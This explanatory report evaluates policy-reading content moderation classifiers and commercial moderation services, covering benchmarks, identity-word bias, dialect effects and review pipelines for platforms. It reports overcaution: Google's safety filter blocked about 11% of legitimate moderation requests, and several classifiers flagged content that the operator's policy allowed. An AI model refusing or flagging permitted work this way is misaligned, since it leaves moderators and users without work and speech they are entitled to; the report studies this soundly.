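Models that reason in writing can produce hundreds of tokens per decision. ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, points out that this makes them slow or expensive to run on every post. Several models released in 2026 do not write out their reasoning. The operator supplies criteria in plain language, and the model returns structured decisions instead of prose. Some suppliers call these decision models.

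PolicyLM, from Musubi Labs, has only 1 billion parameters. According to Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, it scores text under a fixed taxonomy from NVIDIA by default, and in custom mode the operator enters category names with short rules. In both modes it returns one probability per category and generates no text.

In October 2026, Zentropi, Chakrabarti and Willner's company, released CoPE-B-S1, a newer model that judges a post under many policies in a single pass. An ordinary language model can also answer several questions in one prompt, but its answer to one can affect its answer to the next. For example, it may be more likely to label a post harassment if it has just labeled it hateful. According to *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent and runs it on software that processes a long policy once and reuses the result for later posts. Zentropi still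 suggests asking uncertain questions again one at a time when accuracy matters most, so combining questions probably still reduces accuracy somewhat.

CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766 on Zentropi's own steerability benchmark, compared with 0.634 for the company's previous text model. Zentropi also trained the new model on more subjects. The gain is good evidence that the new model improves on the old one, but weaker evidence of how it handles policies that somebody else wrote.

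Mistral AI's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, turns each policy into a yes-or-no question. *Introducing Shieldstral* describes an input with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a question, and the content, which can include an image. The model computes its score from "yes" and "no", as ShieldGemma does by default. The town forum could ask, "Does this post insult an identifiable person, other than an elected official over how they do their job?" The forum would have to rewrite the question when it changed clause 4.

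Mistral's team generated 4.4 million of its 54.1 million training examples to teach the model to tell similar policies apart. A language model rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one. In one example from *Shieldstral*, a text suggests setting a house on fire while people are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" to a question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to one about a neighbouring category.

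On a validation set with a separately designed taxonomy, a version trained only on public data had a recall of 46% and an F1 of 61%. Adding the generated examples raised recall to 95% and F1 to 84%, but lowered precision from 91% to 76%. Averaging the weights of several versions recovered the lost precision and brought F1 to 89%.

On the final test of adaptability, Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%. Shieldstral's score is strong for a model with 3 billion parameters, but the test does not measure whether changing a rule changes the verdict, because it keeps the question the same and changes the text. For example, the classifier must decide whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, for one text that does and another about kidnapping. A classifier could score well and still ignore the exception for elected officials.

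### Tests that change the policy

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a test in which the content stays the same and the policy changes. It has 265 images and 28 policies, with separate rules for settings such as medical education, journalism and services for families. A picture showing nudity may be acceptable under the medical policy but not the family one. Each image appears with seven or eight different sets of policies on average, and nearly all images are acceptable under some sets and unacceptable under others.

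The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of questions about the same image and type of risk whose correct answers differ. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. If image group g contains n(g) such pairs and the model gets c(g) of them right, then

Policy Shift Score = average over all groups of c(g) / n(g)

A model that flags everything gets only one side of each pair right, so it scores 0. If half the correct answers were violations, its F1 would still be 67%, with 50% precision and 100% recall. A model that flipped a coin for each question would get both sides right a quarter of the time and score about 25%.

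| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner, another specialised safety model, do far worse than random guessing. They mostly give the same answer for an image whatever the policy. The general models from OpenAI and Google respond much more to the policy but still fail about half the pairs. People working from the same policies reached an F1 of 90%, so some of these failures may come from models missing a detail in the picture.

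PolicyShiftGuard, the team's own model, learned from pairs much like CoPE's. Its training includes a penalty that applies when the model's score for "violation" under the forbidding policy doesn't exceed its score under the permitting policy by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, margin − [score under forbidding policy − score under permitting policy])

Without this penalty, the larger model's F1 fell from 77% to 59%, even though it trained on the same pairs. With it, the model scored 70% on pairs from policies it had not seen in training, close to its 74% on pairs from policies it had seen. This supports Chakrabarti and colleagues' idea that opposite labels teach a model to use the policy, at least when training also compares the two answers directly.

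Written reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general model, from 19% to 30%, but it also raised the average time per image from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. When Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard to reason in writing, its F1 was 12 points lower than when they trained it to answer directly.

SafeEditBench, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, goes further by including policies that most people would find odd. It has 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the offending detail. People labelled every image under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows every image, while the strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it.

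Policy L1 allowed every image, but the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged more than half of them, for an accuracy of only 47%. Its F1 was 21%, 37%, 71% and 70% under L2 to L5, which are progressively stricter. The model did poorly under L3 and well under L5, whereas the paper describes models as doing well under the conventional policies L3 and L4 and badly under the extremes. F1 also tends to be lower when violations are rarer, so the scores can't be compared directly across policies. The L1 result is easier to interpret, and it shows that the model still flagged content the operator had allowed.

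An older Llama Guard scored 100% under L1 and 0% under L2, L3 and L5. It seems to have labeled almost everything safe, which happened to be correct under L1. A model fine-tuned only on L1 labels showed the same pattern, scoring 0% under all four other policies. A perfect score under one policy is therefore weak evidence that a model would follow another.

Both image tests use short, separate rules, but real policies are longer and their clauses interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer policies, using 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules and expresses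 them through invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The table gives the share of cases in which each model found exactly the right set of rules.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
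| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best model. It scored highest on their more lenient average, but Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set more often at the first and third levels. Stronger general models have come out since and may do better.

Longer policies make an exact match harder even if the rules are no more difficult. If gpt-oss-safeguard-120b were equally accurate on every rule and its mistakes were independent, going from 16 rules to 29 would lower its score from 39% to about 18%. It fell to 2%, so the extra rules alone don't explain the drop. In the last row, the model received one rule at a time along with the related clauses, and its score rose to 42%. This suggests that the model can usually apply an exception once it has been shown which rule the exception modifies, but struggles to find these connections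 in a full policy. An operator can help by splitting up the policy, but must then run the model many times per post.

The mistakes themselves would also matter on a platform. At the first level, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. A moderator relying on such a model could remove a post that quotes an insult in order to complain about it. At the second level, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply.

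These scores probably understate the models' performance somewhat. Language models wrote the conversations and the policies, and the labels treated as correct come from a majority vote of three language models. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. Even if only 1% of the labels for individual rules were wrong, a perfect model would match every label in about 72% of policies with 33 rules. The rules also concern a chatbot's conduct, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well the models would judge posts between people.

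### Wording and order

Two policies with the same meaning can produce different verdicts. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues' summary, Palla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-as-Prompt* that giving a policy directly to a language model leads to inconsistent results because the model is sensitive to small changes in phrasing. Binocular labelling depends on this sensitivity, since it finds ambiguities by looking for texts whose labels change when the policy is reworded.

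Chakrabarti and colleagues' stopping point, an F1 of 0.9, gives an idea of how many posts this could affect. Suppose each of two wordings flags 1,000 posts in a day. At that level of agreement, they flag 900 posts in common, and each flags another 100 that the other allows. Whether those 200 posts are flagged then depends on a difference in wording that nobody intended as a change of policy.

The order of the clauses can also matter. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy Driven Content Classification* compares a policy to a series of sieves, in which a text that fits an early category never reaches the later ones. It advises operators to put the most common categories first, which often means describing allowed content before prohibited content. The town forum might therefore get better results by moving the exception for elected officials above the ban on insults.

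OpenAI advises operators to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually" and to state which rule applies when two conflict. Following this advice also makes a policy clearer to people, but the policy still needs testing. An operator who edits a policy only to make it easier to read should compare the classifier's verdicts on a sample of posts before and after the edit.

### What stays in the weights

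A written policy controls the model's decisions only on the points it spells out. The forum's policy defines an insult as a remark that belittles someone's intelligence, looks or character, but leaves open whether sarcasm counts. If somebody writes "Another masterstroke from Councillor Reed", the model has to classify the post using what it learned in training. If the post leaves out "Councillor", the model also has to infer that Reed holds elected office.

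Training also affects how a model interprets a policy's ordinary words. OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for agreeing with OpenAI's experts, so the model could adopt their reading of unclear terms. Shieldstral accepts an instruction to be strict or lenient, but it learned what these words mean from particular datasets. According to *Shieldstral*, the team used strict instructions for data on attempts to trick chatbots, moderate ones for hate speech and lenient ones for the quality of chatbot replies. They also removed examples where another language model disagreed with the original label. An operator who asks for a strict standard therefore gets one that depends partly on other people's labels and another model's filtering of them.

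Even the supplier may not be able to list these criteria. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models operate by vast networks of tiny rules, "rules by the millions", that escape ordinary regulatory oversight. Some of the criteria may also be accidental. Gomez and colleagues (2024), cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues, found that moderation models of similar accuracy can label the same content differently because of minor choices in training, such as the random numbers used at the start.

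How much a model's weights affect its classifications depends on the policy and the model. The weights matter least for short, separate rules about familiar harms, which most current policy-reading models follow fairly well. They matter more when a policy contains exceptions, and most when it permits something that suppliers usually forbid or uses concepts that were not in the model's training data. Written criteria therefore give operators real control over classification, but the model may not fully apply every policy they write.

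An operator can measure this control for its own rules by collecting borderline posts, writing one version of the relevant clause that prohibits them and another that allows them, and counting how often the classifier is right under both. On the forum, a classifier that outputs 1 under both versions of clause 4 would still enforce a ban on insulting councillors after the owners had chosen to allow such insults.

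## How well AI safety classifiers judge human posts

Suppliers test safety classifiers mainly on chatbot conversations, and the classifiers tend to make more mistakes on posts that people write for one another. General-purpose models often judge these posts better than the classifiers do if they are given the platform's rules. Some of the classifiers' mistakes come from unfamiliar language, and others come from applying a different rule from the platform's or lacking information about who is speaking to whom.

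### How posts differ from prompts

Inan and colleagues argue that chatbot text differs from human posts in style, range of harms and prompt-response pairing. These differences also cause problems when a platform uses a classifier built for a chatbot.

Llama Guard was trained on chatbot conversations, and ShieldGemma's training data includes texts from HH-RLHF, a collection of such conversations, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Posts on a platform can differ from these conversations, since a post may be three words of slang or a caption that makes sense only with its picture.

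Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *GuardEval*, tested classifiers on both chatbot prompts and human posts while developing a rival model. They used macro F1, the average of the F1 for unsafe texts and the F1 for safe ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.90 on XSTest, a set of chatbot prompts, but only 0.55 on OLID, a collection of tweets labelled for offensive language. OpenAI's moderation service scored higher on the tweets (0.73) than on the prompts (0.56). Llama Guard 3 also scored 0.82 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors, so the shortness of tweets alone doesn't explain its low score on OLID. A more likely cause is that its categories cover hate but not ordinary rudeness.

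An operator has to tell Llama Guard whether to judge a user's message or a chatbot's reply, but a forum post is neither. If the operator treats posts as replies, rules written for a chatbot apply to people. Under the first Llama Guard's definition of self-harm, when someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, any response without links to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". This rule is sensible for a chatbot, but in a support group it would count a friend's reply of "I'm on my way over, don't hang up" as a violation.

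Platforms also forbid many things that a chatbot taxonomy leaves out or defines differently. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a test with 23 risk categories for the social network X. The first Llama Guard caught 20% of the violations on average, ranging from 65% in its best categories to 1% in its worst. Llama Guard 2 caught 35% on average and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 12%. Another tool, LLM Guard, caught 77%, but it may also have raised many false alarms, which these recall figures don't measure.

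Finally, posts depend on context outside their text. The meaning of the reply "Do it, coward" depends on whether the post above was about asking for a pay rise or about suicide. An innocent-looking post may link to harmful material. A gay man who greets his friends with a slur is using it differently from a stranger who shouts it at him. In a chatbot, Llama Guard receives the conversation so far, which supplies some context. A platform can likewise give a classifier the thread, and Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which information about the sender and the surrounding discussion improved moderation. But to recognise reclaimed slurs this way, the platform would have to know or guess which of its users are gay.

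### A test on Bluesky posts

The social network Bluesky publishes its users' posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them, so researchers can test classifiers on ordinary traffic. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels from March to December 2025, then put together four sets of 1,000 posts, including posts with images.

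| Set | Where the posts came from | Violations found by annotators |
|---|---|---:|
| Random | All posts on Bluesky | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts closest in meaning to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Verified organisations such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

A violation here means a post that needs one of Bluesky's labels. For example, Bluesky allows consensual adult content as long as it carries a label. An outside image classifier called Hive applies the labels for sexual content, nudity, gore and self-harm, while human moderators decide on labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

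Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements. None of them was a professional moderator. They saw each post without its thread, as the models did, so the test can't show how often missing context leads to a wrong decision. The first two researchers initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number of violations they eventually found.

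The table shows the results for Llama Guard 4, Shieldstral, several general-purpose models and Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's system has no score on the moderated and safe posts because its labels helped to select them.

| Model | Precision, random | Recall, random | F1, random | Recall, moderated | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 9% | 42% | 14% | 53% | 15.3% |
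| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 16% | 50% | 24% | 61% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 83% | 44% | 96% | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | 7% | 96% | 13% | 97% | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 88% | 35% | 96% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41% | 98% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 52% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55% | 67% | 60% | 97% | 0% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 22% | – | – |

The scores on random posts rest on few violations, as the published percentages are consistent with 24 among 988 scored posts. On those figures, Llama Guard 4 with Bluesky's rules flagged 74 posts, 12 of them correctly. Llama 4 Scout, the general model from which Meta developed Llama Guard 4, flagged 66, 20 of them correctly. Chance could explain part of that gap, but not the gap on the moderated posts. More than 800 of those broke the rules, and Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of them, compared with 96%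 for Llama 4 Scout.

Giving Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's rules cut its false alarm rate on posts by verified organisations from 15.3% to 4.5%. Much of this improvement probably came from dropping the model's own categories for elections, defamation and specialised advice, which are everyday subjects for news outlets and health bodies. Adding Bluesky's criteria had less effect than removing the old ones. Recall on the moderated posts rose by only eight points, and the model still missed targeted insults, nudity and graphic pictures, although the rules defined them.

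Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed taxonomy limits how far an operator can adapt a model by changing its prompt. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Scout is much larger than Llama Guard 4, and Llama Guard 4 received Bluesky's label definitions and detailed rules but not its community guidelines.

Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It caught 23 of the 24 violations among the random posts but flagged 338 posts, about a third of them. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as flagged if any answer scored above 0.5, so false alarms added up. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the ten together would wrongly flag about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Shieldstral's actual figure was 33%, so it may have been fairly accurate on each question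 and still unusable when all ten were combined at that threshold.

Shieldstral's training may also have contributed. For the Bluesky test, the researchers put the whole policy into the instruction field, which the model had been trained to use for context and strictness. According to *Shieldstral*, Mistral AI also paired its image-safety data with strict instructions, which could make the model more likely to flag images. Mistral Small 3.2, the general model the researchers used for comparison, flagged 96 random posts and caught 21 violations. It has 24 billion parameters, eight times as many as Shieldstral, so size may explain part of its advantage.

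Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9% on its developers' text benchmarks, compared with 13% on the random posts. Most of that gap exists because violations are rare in ordinary traffic. On the moderated posts its F1 was 91%, but a model that flagged every post there would get the same score, with 84% precision and 100% recall. The random and safe posts are a much better guide to how the classifiers would work on a platform.

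Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best F1 on the random posts. It found 16 of the 24 violations, but about 13 of its 29 flags were wrong. Bluesky's system found three violations and wrongly flagged no posts. On the near-moderated posts, Gemini found 87% of the violations with a precision of 80%. The researchers chose only near-moderated posts that Bluesky had not labelled, so Bluesky's score of zero isn't a fair measure of its system. Bluesky's human moderators also work from unpublished rules and may have found some of the posts acceptable.

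### What helped the general models

The general models did better when they received more of the policy. Given only the label definitions, which total 242 words, they flagged far more posts than the annotators did. Adding detailed rules, with the exceptions to each label, roughly halved how often they flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky's complete policy has 3,014 words, several times the length that OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta's has 26,298, so these results don't show how well a model would apply the rules of the largest platforms.

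Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the detailed rules with past decisions. With ten typical examples for each label, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 59%, almost the same as with rules. Choosing the ten labelled posts most similar to the new one raised the average false positive rate across ten models from 14% to 29%. Many of the extra errors were harmless posts that the models labelled rude. A harmless post can share vocabulary with an insulting one, and the models probably copied the labels of the similar examples. Using examples was also slower. Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, judged about 49 posts with text and images a minute when given the full policy and about 10 when given typical examples.

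A general model can also be subject to its supplier's restrictions. In the tests with examples, a filter on Google's service blocked 11.4% of the requests about moderated posts before Gemini could judge them. About half of these posts had sexual content or nudity. A moderator has to look at such material to label it, so a safety filter meant for chatbot users interfered with moderation.

Even with perfect models, some disagreement would remain. Gemma 4 labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, while Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, allowed it as political opinion. Bluesky's policy contains a clause to support either decision. When two of the researchers judged such disputes between the models, they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.27 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).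 For posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, they preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases. A low score on rudeness is therefore weaker evidence of a poor classifier than a low score on nudity.

### The same classifiers on two tests of hate speech

Chakrabarti and colleagues compared CoPE with competing models on two hate speech tests. One used policies the researchers had written, and the other was Ethos, a public benchmark with its own labels. The table gives F1 scores for both tests and for three other subjects under CoPE's policies.

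| Model | Hate speech, CoPE's policies | Hate speech, Ethos | Sexual content | Self-harm | Harassment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoPE | 91% | 84% | 89% | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 84% | 82% | 88% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma | 80% | 82% | 85% | 78% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74% | 83% | 60% | 73% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 74% | 64% | 70% | 50% |

The gap between CoPE and Llama Guard 3 was 17 points under CoPE's policies but only one point on Ethos. Llama Guard 3's recall was 64% on the first test and 79% on Ethos, while ShieldGemma's precision was 68% and 82%. Both classifiers evidently recognise much of what people usually call hate speech. They lose accuracy when a policy defines it differently, because a classifier with one fixed definition will be too lenient for some policies and too strict for others.

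CoPE's developers ran the comparison, and CoPE had trained on similar policies, an advantage it didn't have on Ethos. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had never trained on CoPE's data but could read its policies, also beat both fixed-category classifiers under those policies. This supports the explanation based on criteria, though not conclusively, because a tool built on GPT-4 produced most of the labels and GPT-4o may label posts in a similar way. Size doesn't explain CoPE's lead over ShieldGemma, since both have 9 billion parameters and started from Google's Gemma 2.

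The results for sexual content show the effect of a narrower definition. Everything Llama Guard 3 flagged was a violation, a precision of 100%, but it missed 57% of violations. This could be acceptable for a platform that wants to keep out only the most explicit material. For harassment, GPT-4o's precision was also 100%, but it caught only 17% of violations, so a general model that reads the policy can still apply a much narrower standard than the policy's author intended.

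Chakrabarti and colleagues left fixed-category classifiers out of the tables for harms that the classifiers' taxonomies don't cover. Llama Guard 3 is missing from the harassment table, and both classifiers are missing from the toxicity table. The researchers had calculated these scores but thought them so poor that printing them would be unfair to the rival classifiers. For a forum considering Llama Guard to moderate rude comments, those would have been the most useful scores. The whole comparison used US English.

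### Five commercial services on four datasets

The services that smaller platforms can rent vary similarly in performance from one dataset to another. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five of these services between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets with roughly equal numbers of harmless texts and hateful or toxic ones. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, averaging 48 words. HateXplain has shorter posts whose hostility is mostly open, SBIC has posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen has machine-written texts that demean groups without slurs.

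Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the service flagged), followed by the false negative rate (the share of hateful or toxic texts that it missed). OpenAI's published ToxiGen figures contradict one another, so the table omits them.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
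| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | – |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

No service did well on all four datasets. Amazon's service made few errors of either kind on Civil Comments but flagged 44% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where all five services flagged at least 41%. On SBIC and ToxiGen, where the hostility is less open, most services erred mainly by missing it. OpenAI's service missed 9% of the violations in HateXplain and 53% in SBIC. An operator who had tested it only on open abuse would not know how much veiled abuse it misses.

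Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless texts in three of the four collections. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have deliberately set the service to be cautious because it expects people to review the flags. A small forum with comments like those in Civil Comments would lose more than half of its harmless comments if it let the service delete them automatically.

Such failures may not show up in a supplier's own figures. Jigsaw reports scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, measured by the area under the ROC curve. That area is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the audit, Perspective also scored 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection Jigsaw had published, but only between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other collections. Amazon had no part in producing Civil Comments, yet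 its service also scored 0.97 there and only between 0.73 and 0.79 on the others.

Some of the misses come from the threshold rather than from how the model ranks posts. OpenAI's service flagged fewer than half of the hateful posts in SBIC, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.81, so it usually scored hateful posts above harmless ones. A lower threshold would catch more hateful posts. The figures date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the model that the audit tested.

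### Identity words, reclaimed slurs and hidden hostility

Hartmann and colleagues also looked for unequal treatment by changing one word at a time. They took a sentence that mentioned a minority, replaced the identity word with one for the corresponding majority, and compared the scores:

difference = score with the majority word − score with the minority word

If a service gives "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight" the same hate score, the difference is zero. The audit made 25,738 such pairs from artificial sentences and 9,190 from real posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, which appears as a negative difference. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A gap of 0.24 can matter in practice, because a sentence that scores 0.30 with "straight" would score 0.54 with "gay" and cross a threshold of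 0.5.

Amazon's service showed the strongest bias overall, mainly against words for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's showed the least. Words for Latin Americans usually scored slightly lower than "white". In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the tested identity words were hateful. A model trained on similarly imbalanced data can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of hate, as an early OpenAI classifier did with "black women."

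Relying on identity words makes a classifier miss hateful posts as well as flag harmless ones. It has little basis for flagging a post that attacks a group without naming it, for example by claiming that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. Hartmann and colleagues found that positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" also lowered the scores of hateful texts. Polite wording can therefore help a hateful post get past the classifier, which may also flag a gay man's post about being abused for his sexuality.

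Google's service produced the most lopsided result, on the ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts, but only half were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. On texts about disabled people, most services erred mainly by missing hate speech. The auditors suspect that they missed it, along with attacks on Asian and Latin American people, because training data contains too few examples.

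Two of the auditors read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives to find out what kinds of text caused the errors. The table shows the shares of each service's false positives in four of the auditors' categories.

| Type of wrongly flagged text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral sentence with an identity word | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
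| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

Counter-speech, a reply that challenges hate, often repeats the words it objects to. If someone writes "Calling immigrants vermin is disgusting", a classifier that reacts to "immigrants" and "vermin" may flag the objection along with the original insult. A platform that relies on its users to argue with abusive people would then be silencing those users.

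The percentages are shares of each service's errors and don't measure how often it misjudges counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed language, for instance, could mean that it handles such language well or that the sample contained little of it. The auditors also found mistakes in the datasets. They considered 10% of OpenAI's false positives and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful, so the true false positive rates are probably a little lower than the published ones. Among the false negatives, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, depending on the service, and the auditors considered another 7% to 12% not hateful.

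Models that read a written policy may still have these problems. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether errors on Bluesky fell more heavily on some groups, either as authors or as targets. Their general models made fewer mistakes overall than the safety classifiers, but could still have had a high error rate for a small group.

### Dialects and other languages

Dialect bias can enter a classifier through the labels it is trained on. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than features of what they call White-aligned English. A model that learns this correlation will flag some Black users for the way they write. A classifier that applies a written policy might avoid this error if the policy specifies that dialect isn't evidence of hostility, but it would still have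 to interpret the words correctly.

There is much less evidence for languages other than English. Meta fine-tuned the first Llama Guard entirely on English data, and Inan and colleagues do not guarantee adequate performance in any other language. The audit of the five services and Chakrabarti and colleagues' tests were also in English. Hartmann and colleagues report that earlier studies, including some on Hindi and Arabic, often found that moderation algorithms perform worse outside English.

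Machlovi and colleagues include one multilingual test, PolygloToxicityPrompts, on which OpenAI's service scored a macro F1 of 0.78 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34. If half the texts were toxic, a model that called every text safe would score 0.33, so Llama Guard 3 may have flagged almost none of the toxic texts. It may handle some of the languages poorly, or its criteria for toxicity may differ from the test's, as with the text about marijuana seeds. The published score combines all the languages, so it can't show which explanation is right.

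A platform could run a small test to find out whether a classifier's mistakes come from the language of the posts or from the criteria. It would have native speakers label a few hundred posts by its rules, translate the posts into English, and run both versions through the classifier. If the classifier did well only on the translations, the language would be the problem. If it made the same mistakes on both versions, the platform would do better to examine the criteria.

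## From score to removal: thresholds, review and use on platforms

A classifier's score affects a post only once the operator ties it to an action, such as hiding the post or sending it to a moderator. The simplest setup uses one classifier and one threshold, but OpenAI uses several stages for its own products. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers. Safety Reasoner, a slower model that reads the policy, then evaluates only the content they flag.

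### One post in a pipeline

Suppose someone writes on a town forum, "Councillor Reed is an idiot and so is his wife. Three winters and the pothole's still there." The forum bans insults against identifiable people but lets users insult elected officials over how they do their job.

A fast classifier scores the post 0.62 for harassment. The forum sends every post scoring above 0.2 to the next stage. It keeps this threshold low because later stages can't correct a mistake on a post that never reaches them. A second model then receives the post and the forum's policy. The policy's exception covers Reed, but nothing in the post suggests that his wife holds office, so the model answers 1, meaning a violation, and cites the rule against insults.

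OpenAI advises operators to send ambiguous cases to manual review. The forum's policy does this when a verdict depends on who somebody is, so the post goes to a moderator, who happens to know that Mrs Reed chairs the highways committee. The exception therefore applies to her too, and the post stays up. If she were a dentist, the moderator would have to choose between deleting the post, warning its author and showing it to fewer people, and the model would output 1 in each case.

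The forum also has to decide what to do with the post in the meantime. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so that users get their answer immediately and the company can still intervene later. For images and its video model Sora 2, the company checks outputs during generation and blocks unsafe ones. A forum that publishes posts before checking them risks exposing readers to abuse, but checking first delays many harmless posts. An hour's delay hardly matters in a thread about potholes but would make a live chat useless.

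Live chat has long relied on fixed-category classifiers, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026). The newer version of PolicyLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, can apply an operator's own policy fast enough for chat.

ROOST offers free software for the steps around the classifier. Osprey, which Discord originally built, is a rules engine that compares events on a platform with conditions the safety team has written and triggers an action when they match. OpenAI suggests letting such rules handle clear cases and calling gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous ones. Osprey then logs which rule called the model, along with the policy category and reason the model returned. Coop, ROOST's other main tool, manages queues for human review. In Off Protocol's June 2026 interview *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, ROOST's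 head of product, Juliet Shen, says that content a platform submits to Coop goes to automated enforcement, whereas reports from users go to manual review. A post that users report can therefore reach a moderator even if no classifier flagged it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a large platform receives 10 million posts in a day, and 50,000 of them (0.5%) break a rule. A classifier with a recall of 90% catches 45,000 of these. If it also flags 2% of the 9.95 million allowed posts, that is 199,000 wrong flags, so its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is only about 18%. On a test set with equal numbers of violating and allowed posts, the same classifier would have a precision of about 98%.

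The general formula is

precision = v × r / (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

where v is the share of posts that break the rule, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The table keeps recall at 90%.

| Share of posts that break the rule | Precision, f = 2% | Precision, f = 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2.7% (random Bluesky posts in Majumdar and colleagues' test) | 56% | 93% |
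| 0.5% (the example above) | 18% | 69% |
| 0.04% (self-harm in OpenAI's 2022 sample of prompts) | 2% | 15% |

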